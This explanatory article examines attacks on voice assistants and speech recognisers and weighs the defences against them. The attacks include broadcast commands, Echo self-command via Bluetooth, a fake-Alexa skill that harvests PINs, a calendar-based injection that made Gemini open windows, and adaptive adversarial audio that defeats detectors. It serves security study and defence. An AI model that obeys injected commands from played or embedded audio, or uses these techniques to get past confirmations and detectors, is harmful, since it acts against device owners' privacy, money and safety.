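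Three months later, Burger King did something similar on purpose. In a 15-second television advertisement, an actor said "OK Google, what is the Whopper burger?" and Google Home speakers in viewers' homes began reading out the Wikipedia article on the burger. Pranksters edited the article and so partly controlled what the speakers said. Google stopped its speakers from responding to the recording within hours, but Burger King soon bypassed the block with new versions of the advertisement.

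In both the Burger King advertisement and the doll's-house broadcast, the devices treated a voice on television as a request from the owner. Neither broadcast was an adversarial example, because nobody had altered a recording to mislead a recogniser. The devices recognised the words correctly, and everyone in the room could hear them. The doll's-house broadcast had no attacker. Language models also mistake outside content for a user's request in a prompt injection. Burger King's advertisement was close to a prompt injection, except that it hid nothing.

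These cases show that an outsider can command strangers' devices without using machine learning. They are weaker evidence of danger, because hearing about a burger does no harm, a customer can cancel an order for a doll's house, and the viewers noticed straight away.

### A speaker that gave itself orders

Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella (2022), in *Alexa versus Alexa*, made an Amazon Echo Dot play recordings of spoken commands, which its own microphone picked up and Alexa obeyed. This showed that an attacker does not need another loudspeaker, such as a television, near the device.

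An attacker who is briefly alone with an Echo can pair a phone with it over Bluetooth. Pairing took 25 seconds on average and needed no PIN. The phone could reconnect later, and in two homes the researchers gave commands from outside, 8 metres away and through two walls. A remote attacker could instead publish a skill that plays a radio station and trick people into opening it, so that one broadcast could command many Echos. The researchers measured only the Bluetooth version, because radio skills were available only in the United States.

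An Echo normally turns its volume down when it hears its wake word, which made longer commands too quiet to recognise. However, after the command "Echo, turn off", the device stopped doing this for as long as the Bluetooth stream lasted. With the best synthetic voice and no obstacles near the speaker, the success rate for "call mom" rose from about 20% to nearly 100%. The researchers then tried several kinds of misuse on their own accounts:

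| Action | Successes | Did Alexa ask for confirmation? |
|---|---|---|
| Switching lights | 14 of 15 | Sometimes |
| Calling a chosen number | 11 of 15 | Yes |
| Buying an item | 5 of 5, once the wrong item | Yes |
| Changing a linked calendar | 8 of 9 | Sometimes |

The confirmation questions did not stop the attack, because the attacker could play a "yes" a few seconds after the command. Esposito and colleagues mention front-door locks as a possible target, but the only household appliances they tested were lights.

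The researchers also tried adversarial commands designed to hide the words from people. These worked too rarely for an attacker to depend on, so the results in the table come from ordinary synthetic speech. Amazon rated the weaknesses as medium severity. The main tests used a third-generation Echo Dot, and success rates may differ on current devices.

### What assistants can do in late 2026

Door locks have some of the strictest checks. Ring, Amazon's home-security company, tells owners of compatible locks that they must first turn on voice unlocking in the Alexa app and enter their account password. Alexa then asks for a spoken code each time they unlock the door by voice. The lock maker Schlage says owners can also include unlocking in an Alexa routine, a series of actions that a single phrase can start. Owners who do this should check whether Alexa still asks for the code.

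Google's *Secondary User Verification* requires companies whose products work with Google Assistant to ask for a PIN before unlocking anything, opening a door, garage, gate or window, disarming an alarm, switching a camera on or off, or restarting a router. Google tells users that the phone app for Gemini, which is replacing Google Assistant, cannot unlock doors or complete security actions that need a PIN. But in the calendar attack, Gemini opened windows after the user had said only "thanks", so the PIN rule for windows may not have covered Gemini or that device.

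HomePod users have to set up voice recognition before Siri will control secure accessories for them, and some requests may also need approval on the owner's iPhone, according to Apple's *Set up voice recognition on HomePod or HomePod mini*. Before HomePod could tell voices apart, unlocking an accessory always required a face scan, fingerprint or passcode on an Apple device, according to iDownloadBlog's *Unlocking HomeKit security accessories via Siri on HomePod requires iOS device authentication*. It is unclear whether that older rule still applies to all locks.

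Whether an attack can make a purchase depends more on the owner's settings. Customers can require a four-digit code, according to Amazon's *Require a Voice Code for Purchases with Alexa*. They can also limit orders to recognised voices, but that limit doesn't cover digital purchases, such as Kindle books, or Amazon Pay transactions, according to Amazon's *Manage an Alexa Voice ID for Purchases with Alexa*. The safest setting, described in Amazon's *Turn Alexa Voice Purchasing On or Off*, disables voice purchasing.

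Alexa+ can also buy tickets, request rides and reserve tables through other companies. According to Amazon's *How Third-Party Services Work with Alexa+*, the customer receives a confirmation email after the order. The email may help someone cancel a concert ticket, but it will probably come too late to stop a taxi. People also seem to be buying more by voice. Amazon says customers complete three times as many purchases with Alexa+ as with the original Alexa, according to Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing* (2026).

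Messages and calendars give an attacker access to private information. Apple's *Make personal content requests on HomePod* gives "Read my unread messages" as an example of what people can ask Siri. This optional feature works with voice recognition. Google's guide to Gemini on smart speakers, *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*, lists calendar changes, reminders and smart home controls among the free features. Subscribers to the most expensive plan can also ask what their security cameras have recorded. The guide does not mention purchases or give a rule for locks.

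Apple launched a new version of Siri, called Siri AI, with iOS 27 in September 2026 (Christoffel, 2026, *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*). Apple (2026) says it can find a hotel confirmation number in an old email and carry out tasks across several apps. AppleInsider expects the next expansion of its abilities within months (*Siri AI won't get more control of Apple apps until Spring 2027*, 2026).

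Apple says app developers no longer have to define the exact phrases that Siri will accept. This could help attackers, because many of the attacks on recognisers produced a sentence with one or two wrong words, which an older assistant might have rejected but a language model might understand. But a language model might also notice that a request to unlock the door makes no sense in the middle of a song.

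### How good are the checks?

A yes-or-no confirmation question offers little protection against someone who controls what the microphone picks up. A PIN is much better because a television advertiser or a song's producer does not know it, although anyone in the room can overhear a spoken PIN.

A malicious skill could also ask for the PIN. Esposito and colleagues built one that posed as Alexa. It sent each request to the real Alexa through another computer and read out the answer, so it seemed to work normally. An attacker could make such a skill ask an invented security question and record the reply. Long pauses in its answers could keep it open for more than an hour without anyone speaking to it.

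Voice recognition would probably block most commands from television broadcasts, but it offers little protection against someone with a recording of the owner. When Google tightened the rules for unlocking Android phones, it warned that a similar voice or a recording could pass its voice check, according to PhoneArena's *Google Assistant on Android phones is getting slightly less convenient*. Studies disagree on how well voices cloned from short recordings pass such checks.

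The third premise is therefore doubtful for locks, which usually need more than a "yes". It is more plausible for purchases on accounts with no code, and for lights, heating and calendars, where a check may be missing or easy to answer. Switching off the lights is a nuisance to most people, but it could make someone on the stairs fall.

### Noticing that something is wrong

Esposito and colleagues also tested their attack in three volunteers' homes, replacing each family's Echo with one of the researchers' own. People in the same room as the speaker always heard the commands it played to itself, and so did people in the next room unless the door was closed. In one home, a person behind a closed door thought someone was talking outside. Nobody in a more distant room could make out a command.

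The volunteers then used the Echo while the false Alexa was running. All of them noticed it was slow and sometimes gave the wrong answer, but they blamed a bug. One person restarted the device after seeing its light blink. The others kept talking to it, and the skill recorded all 41 of their requests. The researchers had told them this was a usability test, which may have made them more tolerant of faults, but the volunteers also said they often got strange replies from Alexa.

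Users can therefore notice a fault without recognising it as an attack. In a separate survey of 18 Echo owners, only 27% knew that a green light meant a call was in progress. Someone who sees the light without understanding it may keep talking while the attacker listens.

Some effects are also impossible to undo. A user can later cancel an order that an attacker placed, but the harm from eavesdropping is complete as soon as the attacker has the information. The fourth premise is therefore easiest to accept for attacks on privacy.

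### What does an attacker gain by hiding the command?

An attacker gains almost nothing by hiding a voice command when nobody is home to hear it. Someone outside can shout through the letterbox, and a compromised Echo can play commands through its own speaker and carry them out while its owner is at work. Esposito and colleagues suggest that an attacker might also choose the night, when the owner is less likely to hear.

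A hidden command is more useful against a phone, because the owner is usually close enough to hear an audible one. Hiding the command could also keep a broadcast attack working for longer. Google could block Burger King's advertisement within hours because viewers across the country had heard the question. If the question had been inaudible, people would have had to work out what had triggered their speakers, and finding the recording might have taken much longer.

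Even if an attacker hides the command, the user may notice the assistant's response. An Echo may answer aloud, light up or ask a question. When Esposito and colleagues secretly paired a phone with an Echo, they first set its volume to the lowest level and interrupted its announcements by repeatedly pressing a button that a remote attacker could not reach.

Tests by Wang and colleagues and by Esposito and colleagues show that hidden commands are also less reliable than plain ones. An attacker has to weigh a better chance of going unnoticed against a worse chance of being obeyed. If a plain command works 90% of the time and the owner is out of earshot half the time, 45% of attempts succeed unnoticed. A hidden command that nobody notices would have to work more than 45% of the time to be the better choice, and most of the adversarial sounds tested on commercial assistants fell short of that.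 Ultrasonic commands come closer, but they require equipment near the device.

### Is there evidence of crime?

The studies by Esposito, Nassi and their colleagues, and by SafeBreach, describe demonstrations by researchers and report no criminal use of the same methods. Esposito and colleagues cite the large survey of Alexa skills as showing that squatting was not used systematically.

This is limited reassurance, because none of these studies set out to search police or court records, and a victim of a hidden command might have nothing to report except an unexpected bill. Still, criminals have easier options. They can use a convincing email to obtain a password that works on every device, whereas a hidden command has to reach a particular speaker and get past any checks its owner has set.

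### The case against worrying

The Gradient's *Speech recognition systems are now vulnerable to adversarial attacks* argued in 2018 that attacks on speech were likely to be less dangerous than attacks on other systems. Speech is rarely the only control over anything critical, and a device can spend ten seconds making sure it has understood a command.

If a burglar hides the command "unlock the door" in a song, the voice assistant will usually ask for a code before obeying it. Google tells users that Gemini's home controls are for convenience and not to rely on them where a failure could cause injury.

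If every command needed a ten-second confirmation, a household that gives 20 commands a day would spend about 20 hours a year confirming them. Companies therefore have a reason to require confirmation for only a few actions. People who often hear the same question may also say "yes" without listening. The self-issued "yes" and SafeBreach's unheard question show that an attacker can sometimes supply or misuse the answer.

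Assistants also have access to much more than they did in 2018. A command that once played music or switched on a lamp can now start a chain of actions involving email, calendars and other companies' services. A check on the last step, such as a payment, does not protect information the assistant has already read. This wider access makes AudioHijack and the attacks on Gemini more worrying than the older attacks on recognisers, although researchers have not shown that AudioHijack works on a finished consumer assistant.

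There are still strong reasons to doubt that hidden sounds pose a practical threat to locks and other well-guarded devices. Those reasons are weaker for assistants that read untrusted messages and can act on several accounts, because an attacker may not need to craft a perturbation or play audio through a loudspeaker.

### Shared homes and people who depend on voice

The person whose account is at risk may not be the person using the device. According to Google's *Set up and manage Voice Match for your home or devices*, if a guest without a voice profile asks a Google speaker for a song, the speaker plays it from the music service of the first person who set up voice recognition. This is harmless for music, but it shows how anyone in the room can use one person's account through a shared device.

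The person who manages the device makes decisions for others. When someone switches a home to Gemini, the new assistant becomes available to everyone there, and the home cannot switch back. The manager can limit spoken searches of the camera history to recognised voices or open them to guests and children. A flatmate who has no say in these settings may therefore appear in recordings that an attacker can search.

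Stricter checks also make voice devices harder to use. In the Google forum thread *Gemini can't control devices that require a PIN*, ElPell asked about a garage door that would not open by voice from a watch. A Google representative explained that Gemini blocks such actions and suggested using the phone app or switching back to Google Assistant. This is an inconvenience for most people, but someone who cannot use their hands might no longer be able to open the door alone.

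People who depend on voice control are also more exposed to untargeted attacks. If a noise stops the assistant from understanding "call my daughter", a person who has fallen and cannot reach a phone may get no help. The attacker does not have to get past a PIN or make the assistant hear a chosen sentence. The Gradient described the errors from untargeted attacks as usually harmless, which is true of a misheard request for music.

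### Recordings that nobody asked for

A false activation happens when a device mistakes other speech for its wake word, which can happen without an attacker. According to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*, when someone speaks to Alexa, the device sends a recording of the request to the company's cloud. After a false activation, that recording may contain private conversation the speaker never meant to share, even if no command follows.

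In 2018, an Echo in Portland, Oregon, recorded a couple's conversation and sent it to one of their contacts. Amazon explained that the device had misinterpreted a word as "Alexa" and later speech as a request to send a message. It asked aloud who should receive the message, interpreted more of the conversation as a name, asked for confirmation, and interpreted further speech as "right". The couple did not notice its questions. These four errors occurred without an attacker, and asking for spoken confirmation did not prevent the recording from being sent.

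An attacker could try to cause such errors deliberately. A sound that wakes the device may be enough to make it record, so the attacker does not have to produce a whole command, which is difficult. The attacker would still need a way to receive the recording, such as a phone call or a malicious skill.

Some newer features give background voices more chances to trigger a device. Owners of Google's speakers can turn on Continued Conversation, which keeps the microphone listening for a few seconds after each answer without a new wake phrase. During that time, the speaker could mistake a voice on television for a follow-up request. Android Authority's *Google's latest Gemini for Home update brings big improvements* reports that an update filters background speech better and ends conversations sooner.

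### Using perturbations to protect a conversation

The same methods can help people who do not want a machine to transcribe them. An article in The Gradient describes a hypothetical small device that would play soft noise to make a surveillance system transcribe a conversation as silence. An eavesdropper with a huge collection of recordings needs text to search it efficiently, so ruining the transcripts would offer some protection even if the recordings remained.

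In 2018 this was impractical, because perturbations did not survive playback and each recording needed a different one. Universal sounds, such as the one that stopped Whisper from transcribing, have since removed the need for a separate perturbation for each recording in some cases. Esposito and colleagues also mention adversarial music that makes commands harder to recognize, which could give a household some relief from an unwanted smart speaker.

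Using noise to hide a conversation is in one way harder than attacking a voice device, because the noise must work on every sentence and against every recogniser the eavesdropper might use, while an attacker needs only one command to work once on one device. The eavesdropper can keep the recording and try again in five years with models that do not exist yet, or just listen to it. The noise could also ruin live captions for a deaf person in the same meeting.

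### A car, a gate and a filter

The consequences of fooling an image classifier vary just as widely:

| System | Possible effect of an error | Opportunity to check |
|---|---|---|
| Car that reads road signs | A collision | A few seconds at most |
| Face-recognition gate | The wrong person gets in | The gate can ask for a document or call a guard |
| Content filter | A banned picture reaches the public | A moderator can remove it later |
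| Voice assistant | An unwanted purchase, a leaked message or an open door | The assistant can ask for a PIN first |

The Gradient contrasts speech with self-driving cars, which have much less time to check their interpretation. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 139 metres in the ten seconds that a voice assistant could spend on a question. The car also cannot safely stop before every sign to check that it has read the sign correctly. It may have other protection, such as a map that shows where the stop signs are, but this has to work immediately.

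An assistant's check on who is speaking is more like a face-recognition gate than its speech recogniser is. An attacker at the gate usually has to stand in front of the camera, where a guard may notice strange glasses or make-up, but someone attacking a voice check can play a recording from another room.

An attacker trying to get a picture past a content filter wants people to see it but the software to misjudge it. A single error by the filter usually matters less than a vehicle collision, but the attacker can upload thousands of pictures and needs only some to get through. An attacker who hides a voice command in a popular video has a similar advantage, because the command can fail in most homes and still work in a few.

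An attacker also often needs a more specific error from a voice assistant than from an image classifier. Untargeted errors can be enough with images, since a car may fail to stop if it classifies a stop sign as almost anything else, and a filter will let a banned picture through if it gives the picture any permitted label. To spend someone's money through a voice assistant, the attacker generally has to make it recognize a particular command, which is harder than causing an untargeted error, and then get past any check that follows.

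## Detecting and resisting the attacks

Defences can aim to produce correct output despite an attack, detect the attack, or limit the harm a successful attack can do. Suppose a song hides the command "open the garage door". A speech recogniser might still transcribe the singer's words correctly, or it might detect the perturbation and reject the audio. Even if it transcribes the hidden command, the assistant can require a PIN before opening the door.

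Whether a defence works can depend on what the attacker wants. A detector that rejects suspicious recordings works well against a hidden command to buy something, because rejecting the recording prevents the purchase. But if an attacker uses noise to garble "call my daughter", rejecting the recording still leaves the caller without help, which is what the attacker wanted.

The results also depend on whether the attacker knows about the defence. An adaptive attack includes the defence in its optimisation, much as an over-the-air attack includes room echoes. Several defences that were nearly perfect against older attacks failed against adaptive ones.

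### Comparing half a recording with the whole

An attacker normally optimises a perturbation for a complete recording, so it may stop working if someone cuts the recording short. Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, based a detector on this. It transcribes the first half of a recording separately and compares the result with the beginning of the full transcript. They tried it on a recording of "then good bye said the rats and they went home", before and after an attack:

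| Recording | Beginning of the full transcript | First half transcribed alone | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | then good bye said the rats | then good bye said the raps | 1 of 6 words, 17% |
| Altered | hey google please | he goes cancer | 3 of 3 words, 100% |

With a limit of 50%, the detector would reject only the altered recording.

On two collections of speech, the test by Yang and colleagues scored a randomly chosen altered recording as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one about 93% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The test splits each recording, so it does not suit one-word commands, which are too short to split.

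They also tried adaptive attacks. Attacking the two halves of a recording separately failed because the recogniser transcribed them differently once they were joined. Attacking one half and the whole recording together worked better, but mainly when the attacker knew where the detector would cut. They concluded that cutting at a random point made the test robust.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes an attack that beat even the random version every time. The attack optimised the whole recording and its first quarter, half and three quarters at once, steering each part towards the beginning of the target sentence. The median perturbation peaked at 46 on the 16-bit scale, only 1 decibel above the 41 for an undefended recogniser.

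The paper also questions the original tests, in which Yang and colleagues' adaptive attacks often failed even though they could make the perturbation as loud as necessary. An attack without a loudness limit should always succeed eventually, if only by drowning out the speech, so the failures suggested a weak attack rather than a strong defence.

### Distorting the sound on purpose

*WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) tested this comparison of transcripts with five mild distortions, which should change the text only if it depends on a fragile perturbation. Against targeted attacks not designed to evade the defence, the detector was right 95% to 100% of the time with each distortion. Its accuracy was lower, at 83% to 92%, against a universal perturbation that only garbled the transcript.

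Detecting an attack was easier than recovering the speaker's words. One masked perturbation made the recogniser output "hey google", but after most of the distortions it correctly output "this is no place for you". With a perturbation designed to survive room echoes, distortion broke up the attacker's sentence but left nonsense such as "lady galogolfe". The detector could reject that recording, but the transcript was unusable.

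For the adaptive attack, Hussain and colleagues made both versions of the sound produce the target sentence t:

minimise c · ‖δ‖² + loss(x + δ, t) + loss(g(x + δ), t)

Here g is the distortion. An undefended recogniser needed a perturbation with an average peak of 0.5% of the speech's peak. The table shows how the detector did against louder ones:

| Distortion | Perturbation's peak relative to the speech's | Detector's accuracy (guessing = 50%) |
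|---|---|---|
| Filtering high and low frequencies | 0.6% | 50% |
| Rounding each sample to 6 bits | 1.5% | 50% |
| Lowering the sampling rate and restoring it | 2.3% | 50% |
| Rebuilding the sound from mel features | 3.4% | 95.5% |
| Rebuilding the sound from mel features | 18% | 50% |
| Linear predictive coding | 3.4% | 86% |
| Linear predictive coding | 15% | 50% |

The two strongest distortions keep little besides what makes speech intelligible. The mel version keeps the energy in 80 frequency bands and has to guess the phase. Linear predictive coding describes each sample as a weighted sum of the 20 before it, plus a remainder:

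x(n) = a₁ · x(n − 1) + … + a₂₀ · x(n − 20) + e(n)

The weights roughly describe the shape of the speaker's vocal tract. The software keeps them and replaces the remainder e(n) with random noise, so a perturbation remains only if it changes the speech sounds.

Hussain and colleagues contrast this with images, where adaptive attacks have easily beaten defences based on distortion. They argue that attacking speech is harder because two whole sentences have to match instead of two labels. That may be part of the explanation, but three of their five distortions failed against fairly quiet perturbations, so the choice of distortion matters at least as much.

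The detector has to transcribe every request twice, and its false alarms block genuine commands. In a household that gives 20 commands a day, a false alarm rate of 1% would block 73 genuine commands a year. Most of these would probably come from people whose speech is already hard to recognise automatically, for instance after a stroke, because transcripts of their speech may change more when the sound is slightly distorted.

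### Forcing the attacker to be heard

*Dompteur* uses its masking filters to make attacks audible, not to stop them all, because an attacker who can change a recording without limit can always replace it with a spoken command. The researchers retrained Kaldi on audio after removing frequencies below 200 hertz and above 7,000 hertz, along with any sound under the masking threshold. They could also raise the threshold by a margin, which removed some audible sound.

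Their adaptive attacker knew about the filters and tried to hide "send secret financial report" in 50 recordings:

| Recogniser | Successful attacks | Average SNR of the successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Kaldi, masked attack | 37 of 50 | 8.7 dB |
| Filtered, no margin | 50 of 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Filtered, 6 dB margin | 46 of 50 | −4.7 dB |
| Filtered, 12 dB margin | 2 of 50 | −15.6 dB |
| Filtered, 14 dB margin | 0 of 50 | – |

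A negative signal-to-noise ratio means the perturbation is stronger than the speech. The researchers say their defence forced attackers to add 24.33 decibels of noise on average, but this figure comes from the two attacks that succeeded at the 12-decibel margin. Most attacks still worked at the 6-decibel margin, so the increase there of 13.4 decibels, or about 22 times the power, gives a better idea of the typical effect.

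Filtering reduced accuracy only slightly. The word error rate (WER) on normal speech was 5.90% for ordinary Kaldi, 6.10% for filtering with no margin and 7.83% with the largest margin. Removing only the very high and low frequencies lowered it slightly, to 5.55%.

The 355 people in the listening test found the perturbations clearly audible, but they could compare each recording with the original. The test therefore does not show whether an owner would find the noise suspicious.

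### Is a loudspeaker talking?

Nearly all adversarial sounds have to be played through a loudspeaker, so defenders can use a liveness check, which tests whether a sound came from a person's mouth. Void, a check published in 2020, measures how a sound's power is spread across frequencies, because loudspeakers and human voices produce different patterns. Such a check requires no information about the perturbation, and it can also stop a replayed recording or a cloned voice.

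Chen and colleagues consider liveness checks promising but note that they work only at short range. They add that images have no equivalent check, because it is impossible to tell from an adversarial picture whether a person or a machine produced it. Face-recognition gates can check for a living face, but liveness checks do not apply to cameras that read road signs.

A strict liveness check would lock some people who cannot speak out of their own assistant. They use a device that reads typed words aloud, so their voice always comes from a loudspeaker.

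Devices with several microphones can also estimate a sound's direction by comparing when it reaches each one. If two microphones are 7 centimetres apart, the delay can be up to about 0.2 milliseconds, or roughly three samples at 16,000 samples a second. A smart speaker could therefore learn to flag commands from the direction of the television, but it might also flag those of an owner sitting in front of the screen.

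Microphone arrays are more useful against ultrasound and lasers. A 25-kilohertz wave is 1.4 centimetres long, compared with 34 centimetres for a 1-kilohertz tone. The body of the device blocks the shorter wave much more effectively, so microphones on the far side should record a much weaker command. A laser pointed at one microphone produces no speech signal in the others. Comparing the microphones' signals requires suitable hardware and doesn't help against a command hidden in an audible song.

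### Training on attacks

Adversarial training aims for correct output rather than detection. In its standard form, the developer trains the model on the perturbations that do the most damage:

minimise over θ: average of [maximum over δ of L(f(x + δ), y)]

Adversarial training is one of the few defences for image classifiers that has held up against adaptive attacks. It takes a lot of computation because the developer has to run an attack during every training step, and attacks on sentences take longer than attacks on labels. Nafez and colleagues' version for private recognisers greatly reduced errors under attack but made transcripts of clean speech slightly worse. Chen and colleagues point out that adversarial training also does nothing against attacks on the microphone.

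Adversarial training protects less well against kinds of perturbation that were not used in training. *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (2023) tested a classifier trained on perturbations that had a limit on the change to each audio sample. The classifier kept 71% accuracy against attacks of that kind but only 65% against attacks with a limit on the perturbation's total energy.

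The paper's own defence, AudioPure, cleans the sound before classification. It adds a little random noise, then removes both the noise and the perturbation with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy sound back into clean sound. The defence held up better across different attacks, including adaptive ones, and did not require retraining the classifier. But it was tested on classifying short sounds, which is easier than transcribing sentences.

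### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing runs the model on many copies of an input, each with random noise added, and takes the most common result. If the noise is much stronger than the adversarial perturbation, noisy copies of the altered input look almost the same as noisy copies of the original, so the most common result should be the same for both. This works well for pictures, because a model will label most of the noisy copies of a panda picture "panda".

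In *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, Olivier and Raj (2021) found that 100 noisy copies of a sentence typically produced 100 different transcripts. No transcript could win a majority, so the researchers voted on each word instead. Suppose three copies give "open a garage door", "open the garbage door" and "open the garage floor". All three are wrong, but the most common word in each position gives "open the garage door".

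They used 16 copies and trained DeepSpeech2, a later version of DeepSpeech, to cope with noise. The stronger of two noise levels raised the word error rate on normal speech from 9.7% to 12%. Without the extra training or the vote, the same noise would have raised it to 63%.

The adaptive Carlini–Wagner attack still nearly always produced the attacker's words, but it needed a much louder perturbation. The SNR fell from 27 decibels for the undefended recogniser to 8 decibels with smoothing, so the perturbation had about 80 times as much power relative to the speech. MP3 compression, a simpler defence, lowered the SNR only to 16 decibels. Smoothing also reduced the WER under untargeted attacks by 20 to 50 percentage points at SNRs of 20 decibels or more.

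### Guarantees for labels and sentences

Tests can show only that particular attacks failed. Smoothing also allows a mathematical guarantee, or certificate, that no perturbation below a certain size can change the result. If a label wins with probability p under noise of standard deviation σ, the guarantee covers every perturbation with a total size below:

R = σ · z(p)

Here z(p) is the point, in standard deviations above the mean, that a normally distributed value falls below with probability p. For p = 0.84, z(p) is about 1, so R is about σ.

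Olivier and Raj proved a similar result for speech, but they had to change the guarantee. If the noisy recogniser's WER against a sentence is below some limit with probability p, it will stay below that limit more than half the time after any perturbation smaller than R. This does not guarantee that the meaning is preserved. With a limit of 30%, "don't open the garage door" would be an acceptable transcript of "open the garage door", because its WER is 25%.

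The guarantee also covers only very faint perturbations. With σ at 0.02 and p at 0.84, R is 0.02 for the entire recording, which allows an average amplitude of about 0.0001 over the 32,000 samples of a two-second request. A perturbation at that limit is about 53 decibels quieter than speech with an average amplitude of 0.05, and far quieter than most of the attacks described so far. Computing the guarantee also requires running the recogniser thousands of times, which Olivier and Raj considered impractical for large models.

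Another approach checks the network's possible outputs directly. For a single label, the check only has to show that no other label can score higher than the correct one. *STR-Cert* (2024) describes the check for connectionist temporal classification, which merges repeated characters and deletes blanks. If three frames read "nno", for example, the output is "no". A perturbation that changes the first frame to a blank or the second to an "o" is harmless, because "_no" and "noo" also collapse to "no". But a perturbation that makes both changes produces "_oo", which collapses to "o". The check therefore has to cover every combination of changes across the frames.

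*STR-Cert* is about reading text in pictures, so the difficulty comes from producing a sequence and not from sound itself.

Image research also has the advantage of shared benchmarks, which let different groups test defences under the same conditions. In their 2022 comparison of recognisers, Olivier and Raj credited these benchmarks with much of the progress on images. They described randomised smoothing as the only strong, principled defence that anyone had adapted to speech recognition. The speech studies above used different recognisers, target sentences and measures of loudness, so their figures cannot show which defence is best.

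### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models* (2026) extends guarantees to spoken dialogue by applying smoothing to models that can listen and talk at the same time. It adds noise to the model's internal representation of the sound. One version adjusts the noise from moment to moment, but the proof requires the same noise with and without the perturbation, so only a version with fixed noise has a guarantee. That guarantee covers perturbations up to about −26 decibels, but the attacks in the paper are stronger, ranging from −20 to 0 decibels.

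Pizarro, Narasimhan and Fischer (2026), in *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, found that attacks succeed less often if the recogniser changes the numerical precision of its calculations. A perturbation tuned to one precision may fail at another, so differences between transcripts produced at different precisions can also reveal an attack. The defence needs no new model. However, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* gives reason for caution, describing a simple adaptive attack that cut the accuracy of a mixed-precision image defence to 1.5%. Pizarro and colleagues also tested adaptive attackers, who had to add highly perceptible noise when the method was combined with a second detector that measures the recogniser's uncertainty.

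Comparing the outputs of several recognisers can also help detect attacks. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists this among current defences, along with cleaning the input and comparing parts of a recording with the whole. Using several recognisers relies on attacks not transferring between them, so two with similar self-supervised pretraining would be a poor choice.

*Beyond Waveform Robustness* concludes that tests with added noise can overestimate how secure a speech recogniser is. It uses a newer kind of attack that alters features of the speech and then rebuilds the sound from them, so the change resembles a slightly different way of speaking. Examples made using only one model, Whisper-small, also fooled several defended recognisers.

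### Checks outside the recogniser

None of these defences helps when the recogniser is right and the request is malicious, as with a cloned voice or a hidden instruction in a calendar. Other parts of the assistant then have to limit the harm:

| Measure | What it can stop | What can get past it | Main cost to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker verification | Commands from strangers, television and most songs | A good clone, a recording of the owner, or a perturbation added to the owner's live speech | It may reject owners when they are ill or tired. |
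| Spoken confirmation | A single command, if the owner hears the question and says no | An attacker who supplies the "yes" or hides the question | Every protected action takes longer. |
| PIN | Attackers who do not know the number | An eavesdropper or a malicious app that asks for it | Users have to remember it and say it clearly. |
| Restricted tools | Actions the assistant has no permission to take | Misuse of the tools that remain | The assistant can do less. |
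| Separating the user's voice from played audio | Commands in uploaded files or from the device's own speaker | Other loudspeakers in the room | Users cannot give commands through recordings. |

A stricter speaker verification setting keeps out more cloned voices but also rejects the owner more often. This is especially hard on people whose voices vary from day to day, as they can with Parkinson's disease. Loosening the setting for those users would make their accounts easier to attack.

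Spoken PINs can exclude people in a similar way. If a recogniser gets each digit right 90% of the time for someone with slurred speech, it will get a four-digit PIN right only about 66% of the time. Typing the PIN on a phone solves this for some people, but not for those who use voice control because they cannot use their hands. Letting each owner choose a PIN, confirmation on a phone or a trusted person's approval would help more people than making one method compulsory.

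Asking the user to confirm an action is safer if ordinary software, rather than the language model, writes the question based on the pending action. The software can then speak the question, such as "Open the garage door?", and show it on a screen. The user can reply through a separate device, so that audio from a loudspeaker in the room cannot confirm the action.

A smart speaker can subtract the sound it is playing from what its microphone picks up, which helps separate the user's voice from that sound. This could stop it from obeying commands in audio it plays itself, but not commands from a television, because it has no copy of the television's audio to subtract. Software can label an uploaded recording as material to analyse and accept commands only from the live microphone. An audio language model may still follow an instruction in the recording, so the software around the model also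 has to enforce this rule.

Restricting an assistant's tools can limit the damage from an attack even if the attack goes undetected. An assistant that is summarising a meeting does not need permission to send email, so the software can withdraw that permission. Even a perfect perturbation in the recording could then only spoil the summary. The restriction has to last as long as the recording's contents remain in the conversation, because a hidden instruction can take effect when the user makes the next request. A user who wants to email the summary would have to start a new conversation or approve the message separately.
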